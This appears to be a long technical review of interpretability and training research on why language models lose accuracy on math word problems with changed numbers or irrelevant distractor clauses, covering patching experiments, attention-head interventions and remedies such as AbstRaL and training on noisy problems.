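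To locate binding, the researchers patched between two versions of the same template that differed only in their values. The effect was 0.62 at layer 39 and 0.26 at layer 40. When they patched only the state just before the answer, in problems solved without a chain of thought, the contribution of attention peaked at layer 40 and vanished immediately afterwards, as expected if heads at that layer copy the numbers from the question to the place where the model uses them. But the boundary is less sharp than the paper suggests, because if the effect starts at 1, more than a third of it had gone before layer 40.

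### How far the stages generalise

The same four steps appeared in the same order in two smaller models, but at different depths. Planning ended about two-thirds of the way through both models, at layer 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 31 of 48 in Qwen-2.5-14B, while in Llama it ended before the halfway point.

The clearest evidence also comes from an unusual setting, in which Llama-3.3-70B answered without a chain of thought. It solved only 24% of the GSM-Symbolic problems this way, so the 1,200 problems used for the table were easy for it. With a written chain of thought, the change at layer 22 appeared again, but the later changes were harder to see because the values and the answer were already in the text.

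Measuring just before the answer is risky when the model has written a chain of thought. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters mostly copy the last number in that chain. The final answer matched the number about 95% of the time, even when the number was wrong. Replacing it with a wrong number reduced accuracy to nearly zero, although every earlier step was still correct. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied more selectively. The patching tests on question tokens avoid most of this problem because the model writes a new solution after the patch.

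Computation may also develop gradually across layers rather than start abruptly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined the internal states of a small Gemma model during sums such as 327 + 471. States for results with different hundreds digits became increasingly distinct through the layers.

### The same number in a harmless clause

The GSM-NoOp set is unreleased and can't be used to separate the effects of extra text, an extra number and a suggested operation. Qu and Gomes therefore built their own set, which includes the comparisons needed to separate them.

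For each GSM-Symbolic template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant clauses. The researchers chose one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. A program then fitted it to the names and numbers of each version. The researchers also wrote a filler clause for each template that used the same number in a context that doesn't suggest a calculation. In the kiwi problem, a filler might mention that Oliver lives at house number five. Another filler had no number. They added phrases such as "as noted" to even out the lengths.

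The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Problems | Llama-3.3-70B, direct answer | Llama-3.3-70B, chain of thought | Gemma-2-9B, chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New values only | 24.1 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Filler without a number | 23.7 | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Filler with the distractor's number | 17.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distractor | 14.0 | 78.0 | 55.6 |
| Relevant clause added | 6.8 | 91.2 | 76.1 |

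With a chain of thought, the distractors lowered Llama's score by 17 points. About 1 point came from the extra text, about 4 from the presence of a number, and the other 12 from what the clause said about that number. Gemma's 30-point loss divides in much the same way, so extra length explains almost none of the drop in either model, at least for a single clause.

An irrelevant number may lower accuracy simply because it appears in the problem. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) studied how words in the context become more likely as answers, even when they are irrelevant. After "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", for instance, "Ottawa" may become more likely as an answer to a question about the colour of mangoes. The study traced the effect to certain attention heads, and turning them off greatly reduced it. If numbers work the same way, a model could use a house number in a calculation without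 any reason to. Nobody seems to have tested those heads on math problems.

Chain-of-thought reasoning changes which kind of added clause hurts performance more. When Llama answered directly, a relevant clause lowered its score by 17 points and an irrelevant one by 10. When it wrote out its working, the relevant clause lowered the score by only 4 points, but the irrelevant one lowered it by 17. Writing out the steps makes an extra operation easy to carry out, but it doesn't stop the model from performing operations the problem doesn't need.

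These distractors were milder than the originals in GSM-NoOp, on which Gemma2-9b-it lost 57 points. Different prompts may explain some of the gap between the two results, but the difference in clauses probably explains more. No outside solver checked whether the new clauses were irrelevant, so the objection about ambiguous clauses also applies here, though less strongly.

### Where the distractor takes effect

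To find where distractors cause failures, Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the filler version but failed the distractor version. They replaced the question's states in the distractor version with those from the filler version, one layer at a time, and let the model write a new solution. The patching effect was 1.00 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.10 by layer 36, where removing the distractor from the question's states did little to correct the answer.

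The fall occurred in the same layers as when a relevant clause was added. Qu and Gomes conclude that the distractor corrupts the operation plan. They argue that the effect should disappear by layer 22 if the distractor disrupted schema abstraction, and last until layer 40 if it put the wrong numbers into an otherwise correct plan. The result held with the number-free filler, and the fall also occurred in the planning layers of Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, however, the 346 pairs come from only 25 templates, so a few clauses could have a large influence on the result.

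This result could also mean that the network processes all differences in wording by layer 36, whether or not they affect the plan. The filler and the distractor contain the same number and differ only in wording, and the same is mostly true of the padded problem and the one with the relevant clause. The binding test is the only one in which the two problems differ in numbers alone, and the only one in which the effect lasted until layer 40. One could check this reading by changing the question from Janet's eggs to her sister's, which would change the choice of number but not the operations. If the effect of this change also disappeared by layer 36, the boundary would not be specific to operations.

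Patching also can't show whether a plan is mistaken or reasonable. A solver who thinks that Oliver doesn't count small kiwis has a different plan too, and it would presumably form in the same layers.

Experiments on models trained from scratch support the emphasis on planning. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small networks on artificial word problems in which many quantities were irrelevant to the question. The training solutions included only the necessary steps. The networks solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity. Probes of the networks' internal states could identify the necessary quantities before the networks began writing a solution.

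The team then studied cases where the model included an unnecessary step, which they made more common by replacing the question at the end of each problem. On the harder problems, the probe classified about 90% of all quantities correctly, but it was right about only 20% of the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate. The network's internal states had usually represented those quantities as necessary from the start. Ye and colleagues call these planning errors. The evidence is a correlation, and these networks were trained throughout to ignore irrelevant information, but the mistake is of the same kind as subtracting the kiwis.

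### Turning attention heads up and down

*Lost in the Noise* found that a reasoning model attended more to distractors when its answer was wrong, but this was only a correlation. Qu and Gomes intervened on the model by altering the attention heads that attend to the distractor.

They started from the moment when a failing solution first uses the distractor. For the kiwis, this would be the start of the sentence that subtracts the five small ones. They then scored each head by how much its attention to the clause made the model more or less likely to begin that sentence:

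score = Σ aₚ × wₚ

Here aₚ is the head's attention to token p, wₚ is how strongly the information copied from that token favours the start of that sentence, and the sum runs over the tokens of the clause. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads had a positive score, meaning they pushed towards using the distractor, and 134 had a negative score.

The researchers then switched heads off on problems that the model had solved, and doubled their output on distractor problems that it had failed. The table gives the percentage answered correctly afterwards:

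| Heads altered | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Switched off, solved problems** | | | |
| Heads pushing towards the distractor | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| Heads pushing against it | 47 | 27 | 0 |
| Random heads from other layers | 98 | 82 | 91 |
| **Doubled, failed distractor problems** | | | |
| Heads pushing towards the distractor | 33 | 37 | 24 |
| Heads pushing against it | 51 | 31 | 26 |
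| Random heads from other layers | 19 | 22 | 21 |

Llama got only 2% of the previously solved problems right with both sets switched off. This shows that the heads do something essential. It is weaker evidence that they are a special planning mechanism, because the random heads used for comparison all came from outside layers 23 to 36. Switching off 297 heads in those 14 layers removes about 21 from each, while the same number spread evenly over the other 66 layers would be four or five from each. Removing many heads from neighbouring layers could well do more harm whichever heads they are, so random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. The paper calls the set compact, but it makes up more than a quarter of the heads in those layers.

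Two annotators classified the errors in 60 failed solutions for each condition, without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that 91% of the failures were planning errors when the chosen heads were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to spread over each 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles across, so it takes 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads off, the model had the right plan but made a rounding error and answered 5,570. With the chosen heads off, it answered 398. These were ordinary problems, and the annotators did not classify failures caused by distractors.

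Doubling the heads that push against the distractor recovered 51% of Llama's failures, while doubling random heads recovered 19%. The recovery with random heads suggests that many failures were close calls. Similarly, Codex could usually solve problems with distractors in at least one of 20 attempts. Llama failed about 22% of the distractor problems, so recovering half of those would raise its accuracy from 78% to about 89% if no correct answers were lost. The experiment covers only failed problems, so it doesn't test whether doubling the heads would make correct answers wrong.

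Doubling the heads that push *towards* the distractor also helped, which is odd if they cause the failures. Qu and Gomes explain that the score measures only the effect a head has by attending to the clause, while doubling the head strengthens all its effects, including any useful planning. The two labels are therefore a poor guide to what the heads do overall. In Qwen, doubling either set recovered only 3 to 5 points more than doubling random heads, which is within the margin of error, so the evidence that these heads can repair distractor failures comes mostly from one model.

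### What this implies for changed values

Together, these results suggest that the two drops have different causes. A distractor leads the model to form a wrong plan, which every later step follows. New values enter only at layer 40, when the plan is already complete, so they can cause errors in carrying out the plan but not in the plan itself. This would fit the results on GSM-Plus, where models that wrote programs lost less accuracy than other models when numbers changed, but not when distractors were added.

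The binding tests, however, used only pairs in which the model solved both versions, so they show where values enter when the model succeeds, not where errors arise when new values lead to failure. New values might also disrupt the plan. Shrestha and colleagues found that small models made more logical errors with larger numbers, although the correct plan stayed the same. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports possible signs of weak binding in only one of its models. A wrong value makes an answer wrong just as a wrong plan does, so the size of a drop in accuracy depends on how often a stage fails, not on where it comes in the sequence.

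The missing experiment is to patch activations from a version of a problem that the model solved into a version from the same template that it failed. If the failure lay in binding or arithmetic, patching should correct the answer until about layer 40. If patching stopped working by layer 36, the new values would have affected the plan. Llama got about 250 of the 5,000 GSM-Symbolic problems wrong even with a chain of thought, so there are enough failures to study.

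Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, did study failures after small changes, but their changes were not quite the relevant ones. They took 677 GSM8K problems and either swapped the characters' names or rewrote the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Only the name swaps are instantiation shifts, because the rewritten numbers keep their values. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model solved the original but failed the changed version:

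| Model | New names | New number format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 |

These figures overstate the net drop because they leave out the problems that a model failed at first and then solved. Even so, they are hard to believe. New names alone did not lower average accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, and rewording barely lowered it on GSM-Plus. The percentages are shares of all the pairs, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63% of the originals in the number-format group, but Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 42% and 56% for the versions released just before and after it. Even if Mistral-7B had solved 80% of the originals, it would have failed nearly four-fifths of those because of a change like "5 dollars". A fault in the rewritten problems or in the scoring seems more likely.

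Han and colleagues also tried to rescue 60 failures per model by patching in states from the original problem. This worked for 43 in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They infer that the failures are localised in Llama-3 and spread through the network in the other two models. But patching all the differing tokens at an early layer should nearly recreate the original question, and so should rescue most failures in any model. The numbers may be low because "$5" and "5 dollars" differ in length. Han and colleagues don't explain how they matched up the tokens.

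One of their measurements is relevant to where in the model changed names might act. They recorded the first layer at which the changed problem altered the model's provisional prediction. In Llama-3-8B, the average was layer 13.0 for problems that went from right to wrong and 14.7 for the others. Cheng's team found that Llama-3-8B determines the operation at layers 13 and 14 and brings in the numbers at 15 and 16. So in the failures, a new name or number format may already have been interfering while the model was determining the operation. But the two averages differ by less than two layers, and the difference depends on the same doubtful set of failures.

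## Training and prompting experiments

Attempts to fix the two drops also provide evidence about their causes. If a remedy removes the drop from new values but leaves much of the drop from distractors, the two drops must have at least partly different causes. AbstRaL, a training method from Gao and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, had roughly this effect on all nine models they tested.

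### Reasoning with symbols

AbstRaL solves a problem in four steps. In one of the paper's examples, Jaime has 64 eggs and two trays that hold 24 eggs each, and the solver must find how many eggs won't fit.

1. **Recognise the conditions.** A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaces every number in the problem with a symbol. Each tray now holds in0 eggs, and Jaime has in1 eggs and in2 trays. A separate list records that in0 = 24, in1 = 64 and in2 = 2.
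2. **Reason with the symbols.** The model in training lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, then takes them one at a time. For each, it restates the relevant conditions and writes a formula. The eggs that fit are in0 × in2 = out0, and the eggs left over are in1 − out0 = out1.
3. **Extract the abstraction.** A program copies out the formulas and discards the words.
4. **Compute the answer.** An equation solver puts the numbers back, which gives out0 = 48 and out1 = 16.

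In the notation used for Janet's ducks, the model finds the plan f in the second step without the values v, which return only in the fourth step. The formulas for Jaime's eggs also give the right answer, 29, when the problem is changed to Arash's 302 crackers and seven trays that hold 39 each. With an ordinary chain of thought, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the right plan for the crackers but calculated 7 × 39 as 280 and answered 22.

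Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the worked solutions to GSM8K's training problems in this format, and the team kept the 6,386 out of 7,473 whose formulas gave the right answer. The models first learned to reproduce these solutions through supervised fine-tuning. This taught them the format, but the formulas they wrote often didn't fit new problems. The team therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model writes 16 solutions to the same problem and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

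### The two rewards

A solution earns 2.5 points if its formulas give the right answer and nothing if they don't. It also earns up to 1.5 points for resembling the reference formulas:

symbolic reward = 1.5 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer list)

To calculate the edit distance between two sets of formulas, a program splits each set into a list of symbols and operators. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

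The error in the kiwi problem makes a convenient example. Let in0 be Friday's 44 kiwis, in1 Saturday's 58, in2 the 2 in "twice" and in3 the five small kiwis:

Correct formulas: in2 × in0 = out0 ; in0 + in1 + out0 = out1

Mistaken formulas: in2 × in0 − in3 = out0 ; in0 + in1 + out0 = out1

The first list has 13 items, counting the separator, and the second has 15. Deleting the minus sign and in3 turns the second into the first, so the edit distance is 2:

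1.5 × (1 − 2/15) = 1.3

The mistaken solution earns 1.3 points in total and the correct one earns 4. The symbolic reward gives credit for a mostly correct plan. Unlike the first reward, it also slightly penalises an unnecessary calculation that doesn't affect the answer.

### What AbstRaL repaired

Gao's group compared AbstRaL with two alternatives. One was to put eight worked examples in the prompt, with no extra training. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K, in which models learned from solutions with the actual numbers and earned a reward only for the right answer. Averaging the GSM-Plus results of the nine models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, gives these drops in percentage points:

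| Method | New numbers of the same length | Distractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight worked examples | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.1 | 22.1 |
| AbstRaL | 0.0 | 9.4 |

AbstRaL eliminated the drop from new numbers but only about two-fifths of the drop from distractors. The remaining 9.4-point drop was larger than the models' drop from new numbers without extra training.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest model and the strongest. "Changed numbers" is the average accuracy across new numbers of the same length, longer numbers, and decimals or fractions.

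| Model and method | Original | Changed numbers | Distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | | | |
| Eight worked examples | 42.4 | 34.8 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 30.9 | 15.2 |
| AbstRaL | 46.7 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Eight worked examples | 91.8 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| AbstRaL | 89.2 | 89.1 | 82.3 |

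The gain in accuracy on distractor problems varied between models. For the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on these problems rose only from 79.4% to 79.5%, a difference of two problems, although changing the numbers no longer lowered accuracy.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy gap between problems with original and changed numbers closed partly because accuracy on the originals fell. Gao's group read the 35 original problems that this model solved with worked examples but failed with AbstRaL, and attributed all 35 failures to small misreadings. In one problem, Bill starts on the 3rd floor and rides up to the floor that is six more than four times his starting floor, which is the 18th. The model took 18 as the number of floors he travels and answered 21.

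### Why the number drop disappeared

AbstRaL largely removes the effect of new numbers by replacing the numbers with symbols. A version of Janet's problem with 16 eggs and one with 20 then become the same text. The models always chose the most probable next token, so they should write the same solution to both. Each of the nine models has the same score on the original problems, on new numbers of the same length and on longer numbers. This doesn't show that the models got better at handling unfamiliar numbers, because symbols had replaced those numbers.

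Other results suggest that the text wasn't always the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on GSM-Symbolic still had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across sets that differed only in their numbers. A version of Qwen2.5-0.5B without reinforcement learning scored 38.0% on changed numbers and 35.7% on the originals. The first step may sometimes replace numbers inconsistently, but that would make the exact ties on GSM-Plus hard to explain.

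Replacing numbers with symbols can't remove distractors in the same way. The first step also gives irrelevant numbers a symbol, so the number of small kiwis, five, becomes in3, and the model still has to decide whether in3 belongs in the calculation. Models can evidently include an irrelevant quantity without seeing any digits.

The equation solver contributed little. In one test, each trained model carried out all four steps itself, including the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 88.6% on changed numbers and 81.8% on distractors, almost the same as with the solver. So the model that got 7 × 39 wrong mid-solution could calculate well enough when arithmetic was a separate task. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B seldom repeated its arithmetic errors when given only the calculation.

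### Listing the sub-questions first

The clearest evidence that the two drops have different causes comes from a version of AbstRaL with a simpler solution format. Gao's group kept the symbols, the formulas and the reinforcement learning. They removed the opening list of sub-questions and the restated conditions from the training solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and solution format | Original | Changed numbers | Distractor |
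| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, full format | 46.7 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, simpler format | 42.4 | 42.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full format | 89.2 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, simpler format | 88.6 | 88.4 | 66.8 |

With the simpler format, worked examples and no extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 15.5 points on problems with distractors but only 0.7 points on problems with changed numbers. After extra training, its loss on distractors grew to 21.8 points. The result for the 0.5B model is harder to interpret because its accuracy fell on every kind of problem, though it fell three times as far on distractors as on the others.

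So the symbols protected the models against new numbers, while the sub-questions and restated conditions gave most of the protection against distractors. A model that lists its sub-questions first has to plan most of the solution before it calculates, and an irrelevant remark about small kiwis doesn't answer any of them. This fits Qu and Gomes's evidence that distractors corrupt the plan. However, Gao's group removed the sub-questions and restated conditions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They also reported this test for only two models, both from the Qwen family.

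Results for SyReLM, an earlier method that Gao's group also tested, support the same conclusion. SyReLM also combines symbolic solutions with reinforcement learning, but it writes the solutions in a programming or formal language. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reduced the drop caused by changed numbers from 7.6 to 2.8 points but left the drop caused by distractors at about 20. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reduced each drop by about 3 points.

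Reinforcement learning made AbstRaL more accurate but not much more resistant to distractors. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 6.9 points on the original problems and 7.8 points on those with distractors, so the gap narrowed by only about a point.

Even with the full format, a model may still use the irrelevant clause in a calculation. In one problem, a race has 240 runners, of whom 80 are Japanese and the rest Chinese. The Chinese team has 60 boys, and the solver must find how many girls it has (100). The irrelevant clause says that the Japanese runners are 30 girls and 50 boys. With an ordinary chain of thought, Qwen2.5-Math-7B added the 50 Japanese boys to the 60 Chinese boys, subtracted the total from 160 and answered 50. After AbstRaL training, it still added the Japanese girls and boys in a separate sub-question, but it never used the result and answered 100.

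### Ordinary training can make distractors worse

Ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K lowered accuracy on distractor problems in eight of the nine models. These drops were often much larger than the drops on the original problems. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.0% to 54.7% with distractors, but only from 85.7% to 82.3% without them. Mathstral-7B fell from 68.1% to 55.4% with distractors and from 80.7% to 79.5% without.

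This fits the suggestion by Mirzadeh and colleagues that training teaches models to use every number, and the GSM-DC training results are also consistent with it. But in this comparison, the scores before training come from prompts with eight worked examples, so the training may not be the only difference.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the exception, since the same training raised its distractor accuracy from 76.3% to 81.5%. Gao's group doesn't explain why. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.4% to 63.3%, so neither model size nor the training problems alone can account for the difference.

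Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for finding the information it needs. *Lost in the Noise* tests such a reward, called RARE, which improved reasoning models' results both with and without distracting context. The tests include random documents and other kinds of noise, so they don't isolate RARE's effect on problems with a single irrelevant clause.

### Training on irrelevant numbers

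A more obvious remedy is to train models on problems with distractors. *Cutting Through the Noise* tried this with PROBLEMATHIC, the dataset whose rules forbid an added number from sharing a unit with any number already in the problem.

*Cutting Through the Noise* also compares both kinds of change on GSM8K. Five models answered GSM-8K-Adv, the paper's generated set with irrelevant numbers, and an earlier study's versions of GSM8K with new values. New values lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.1 points and irrelevant numbers by 4.6, though faulty clauses may have inflated the second figure. The maximum drop reported for irrelevant numbers is 6% in one version of the paper and 24% in the 2025 workshop version.

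For the training experiment, the researchers used a prompt to add irrelevant numbers to existing problems, and GPT-4 wrote the solutions. In one problem, a shelter has 8 puppies in 500 cubic feet. Another 19 arrive, the shelter grows to 700 cubic feet, and people adopt 3 puppies a day. The solution identifies the volume as irrelevant, then lists the numbers that matter before calculating (8 + 19) / 3 = 9 days.

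The researchers trained three models on clean problems, on problems with irrelevant numbers ("noisy" in the table), or on both. The table gives accuracy in percent on test problems with irrelevant numbers:

| Model | One step: clean / noisy / both | Several steps: clean / noisy / both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.6 / 50.8 / 44.0 | 22.0 / 28.4 / 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 / 50.8 / 38.5 | 22.9 / 27.6 / 23.6 |
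| Llama-2-13B | 62.3 / 60.7 / 63.9 | 19.3 / 29.4 / 18.3 |

Training on noisy problems instead of clean ones raised accuracy by an average of about 7 points on both sets. The average gap in accuracy between clean and noisy test problems shrank from 10.1 to 2.6 points on one-step problems and disappeared on longer ones. The models still failed more than two-thirds of the longer problems, so a small gap doesn't mean that they reasoned well.

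These tests are small. On the noisy one-step problems, Llama-2-7B's gain of 8 points is five problems and Llama-2-13B's loss is one.

Models trained on both clean and noisy problems gained little or nothing, which is puzzling. If the noisy problems had taught them to recognise irrelevant numbers, adding clean problems shouldn't have removed that ability. Models trained only on noisy problems may instead have learned to treat part of every problem as irrelevant. That would help on a test where every problem contains something irrelevant, but it could reduce accuracy elsewhere. On clean problems with several steps, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 25.7%, but Llama-2-13B's rose from 20.4% to 28.7%.

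The researchers repeated the comparison on MultiArith, an older set of word problems. Training on noisy problems raised accuracy on the noisy version of MultiArith by 7 to 14 points. The researchers generated that version with their own prompting method, so the result is better evidence that the gains extend to new stories than that they extend to new kinds of distractor.

Nobody has shown that the gains extend to clauses like the one about small kiwis. The rule about units keeps such clauses out of the training problems. Eighteen of the handwritten test problems contain a clause that is a closer match, such as one about sugar for cookies in a question about brownies, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

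AbstRaL offers better evidence of transfer. Its training problems came from GSM8K and had no added distractors, yet accuracy on distractor problems rose in all nine models, though only barely in one. AbstRaL also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 43.7% to 54.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks that extends beyond arithmetic. Gao's group did not test AbstRaL on NoOp clauses.

### Distractors in the worked examples

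Putting distractors in a prompt's worked examples takes fewer resources than training a model on them. Such examples helped Codex on problems with distractors, but they did not help the four later models tested on NoOp clauses. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that such examples can also lower accuracy on ordinary problems.

The prompts contained 16 worked examples from PROBLEMATHIC. A quarter, half, three-quarters or all of these examples included added irrelevant numbers. For instance, an example might now give the weight of four marbles as 50 kg and the total weight after adding seven more as 100 kg. The solutions and answers were unchanged and still correct. The problems the models then had to solve contained no irrelevant information.

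On one-step problems, the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2 became noticeably less accurate as more of the worked examples contained irrelevant numbers. On longer problems, only the 7B version became clearly less accurate. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model infers from worked examples what kind of problem to expect as well as how to solve it. Examples full of irrelevant numbers may then mislead it when every number in a problem matters.

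They also work out when such an example should help. Let m be the share of the model's reliance on its examples that goes to the noisy ones, and let w be the share that goes to one noisy example in particular. Removing that example changes m to

(m − w) / (1 − w)

With 16 equally influential examples, half of them noisy, removing one noisy example lowers m from 0.50 to about 0.47. That example was hurting accuracy if the model makes more errors as m rises, and helping if it makes fewer, perhaps because the test problems also contain distractors. The derivation doesn't show which case applies to a given model, so it can't explain why Codex benefited and the four later models didn't.

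Newer models seem less sensitive to noisy examples, at least on logic puzzles. Qiu's team added irrelevant facts to eight worked examples and shuffled the order of the facts. When all eight examples were noisy, accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model. The shuffling may have caused some of these losses.

Noise in the worked reasoning can reduce accuracy more. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* reports that irrelevant thoughts in the example solutions lowered accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%. Self-consistency, the voting method that helped Codex most on GSM-IC, was of limited use here. Voting can cancel out occasional mistakes, but it helps less when the prompt leads every attempt toward similar mistakes.

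### Rewriting the problem before solving it

Another remedy, used in *R3 Prompting* (2023), is to have the model pick out the key sentences and rephrase the problem before solving it. The prompt demonstrates the first step with examples that contain distractors, such as a remark that Josh's father works 8 hours a day. This approach works only if models can tell which sentences matter. In *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a set of primary school problems containing irrelevant information and found that models can identify the irrelevant parts.

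*GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to get a model to refine a problem before solving it. Prompting alone improved performance by 2% to 12%, supervised fine-tuning by 4% to 13%, and reinforcement learning by 3% to 25%. Noise harmed open models, such as the Llama and Qwen families, more than closed ones.

Zhang and colleagues designed GSM-Noise to reflect the many ways real users' questions can be messy, and refining a question includes reorganising it as well as removing irrelevant details. These gains therefore don't show how much rewriting can reduce the drop in accuracy caused by distractors. A model could improve on badly worded questions and still be misled by irrelevant details, for example by subtracting the small kiwis.

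Rewriting also leaves the hardest decision to the model, which must still judge whether each clause matters before the problem is solved. If the rewrite keeps the remark about small kiwis, the solver may still be misled, and if it drops a relevant clause, it creates a new error. For example, in one version of Janet's problem she uses two eggs a day for a hair mask. Dropping that clause would change the answer from $14 to $18, and no later step could recover the lost information. A fair test of rewriting would therefore include added relevant clauses as well as distractors. GSM-Plus already has both for each seed problem.
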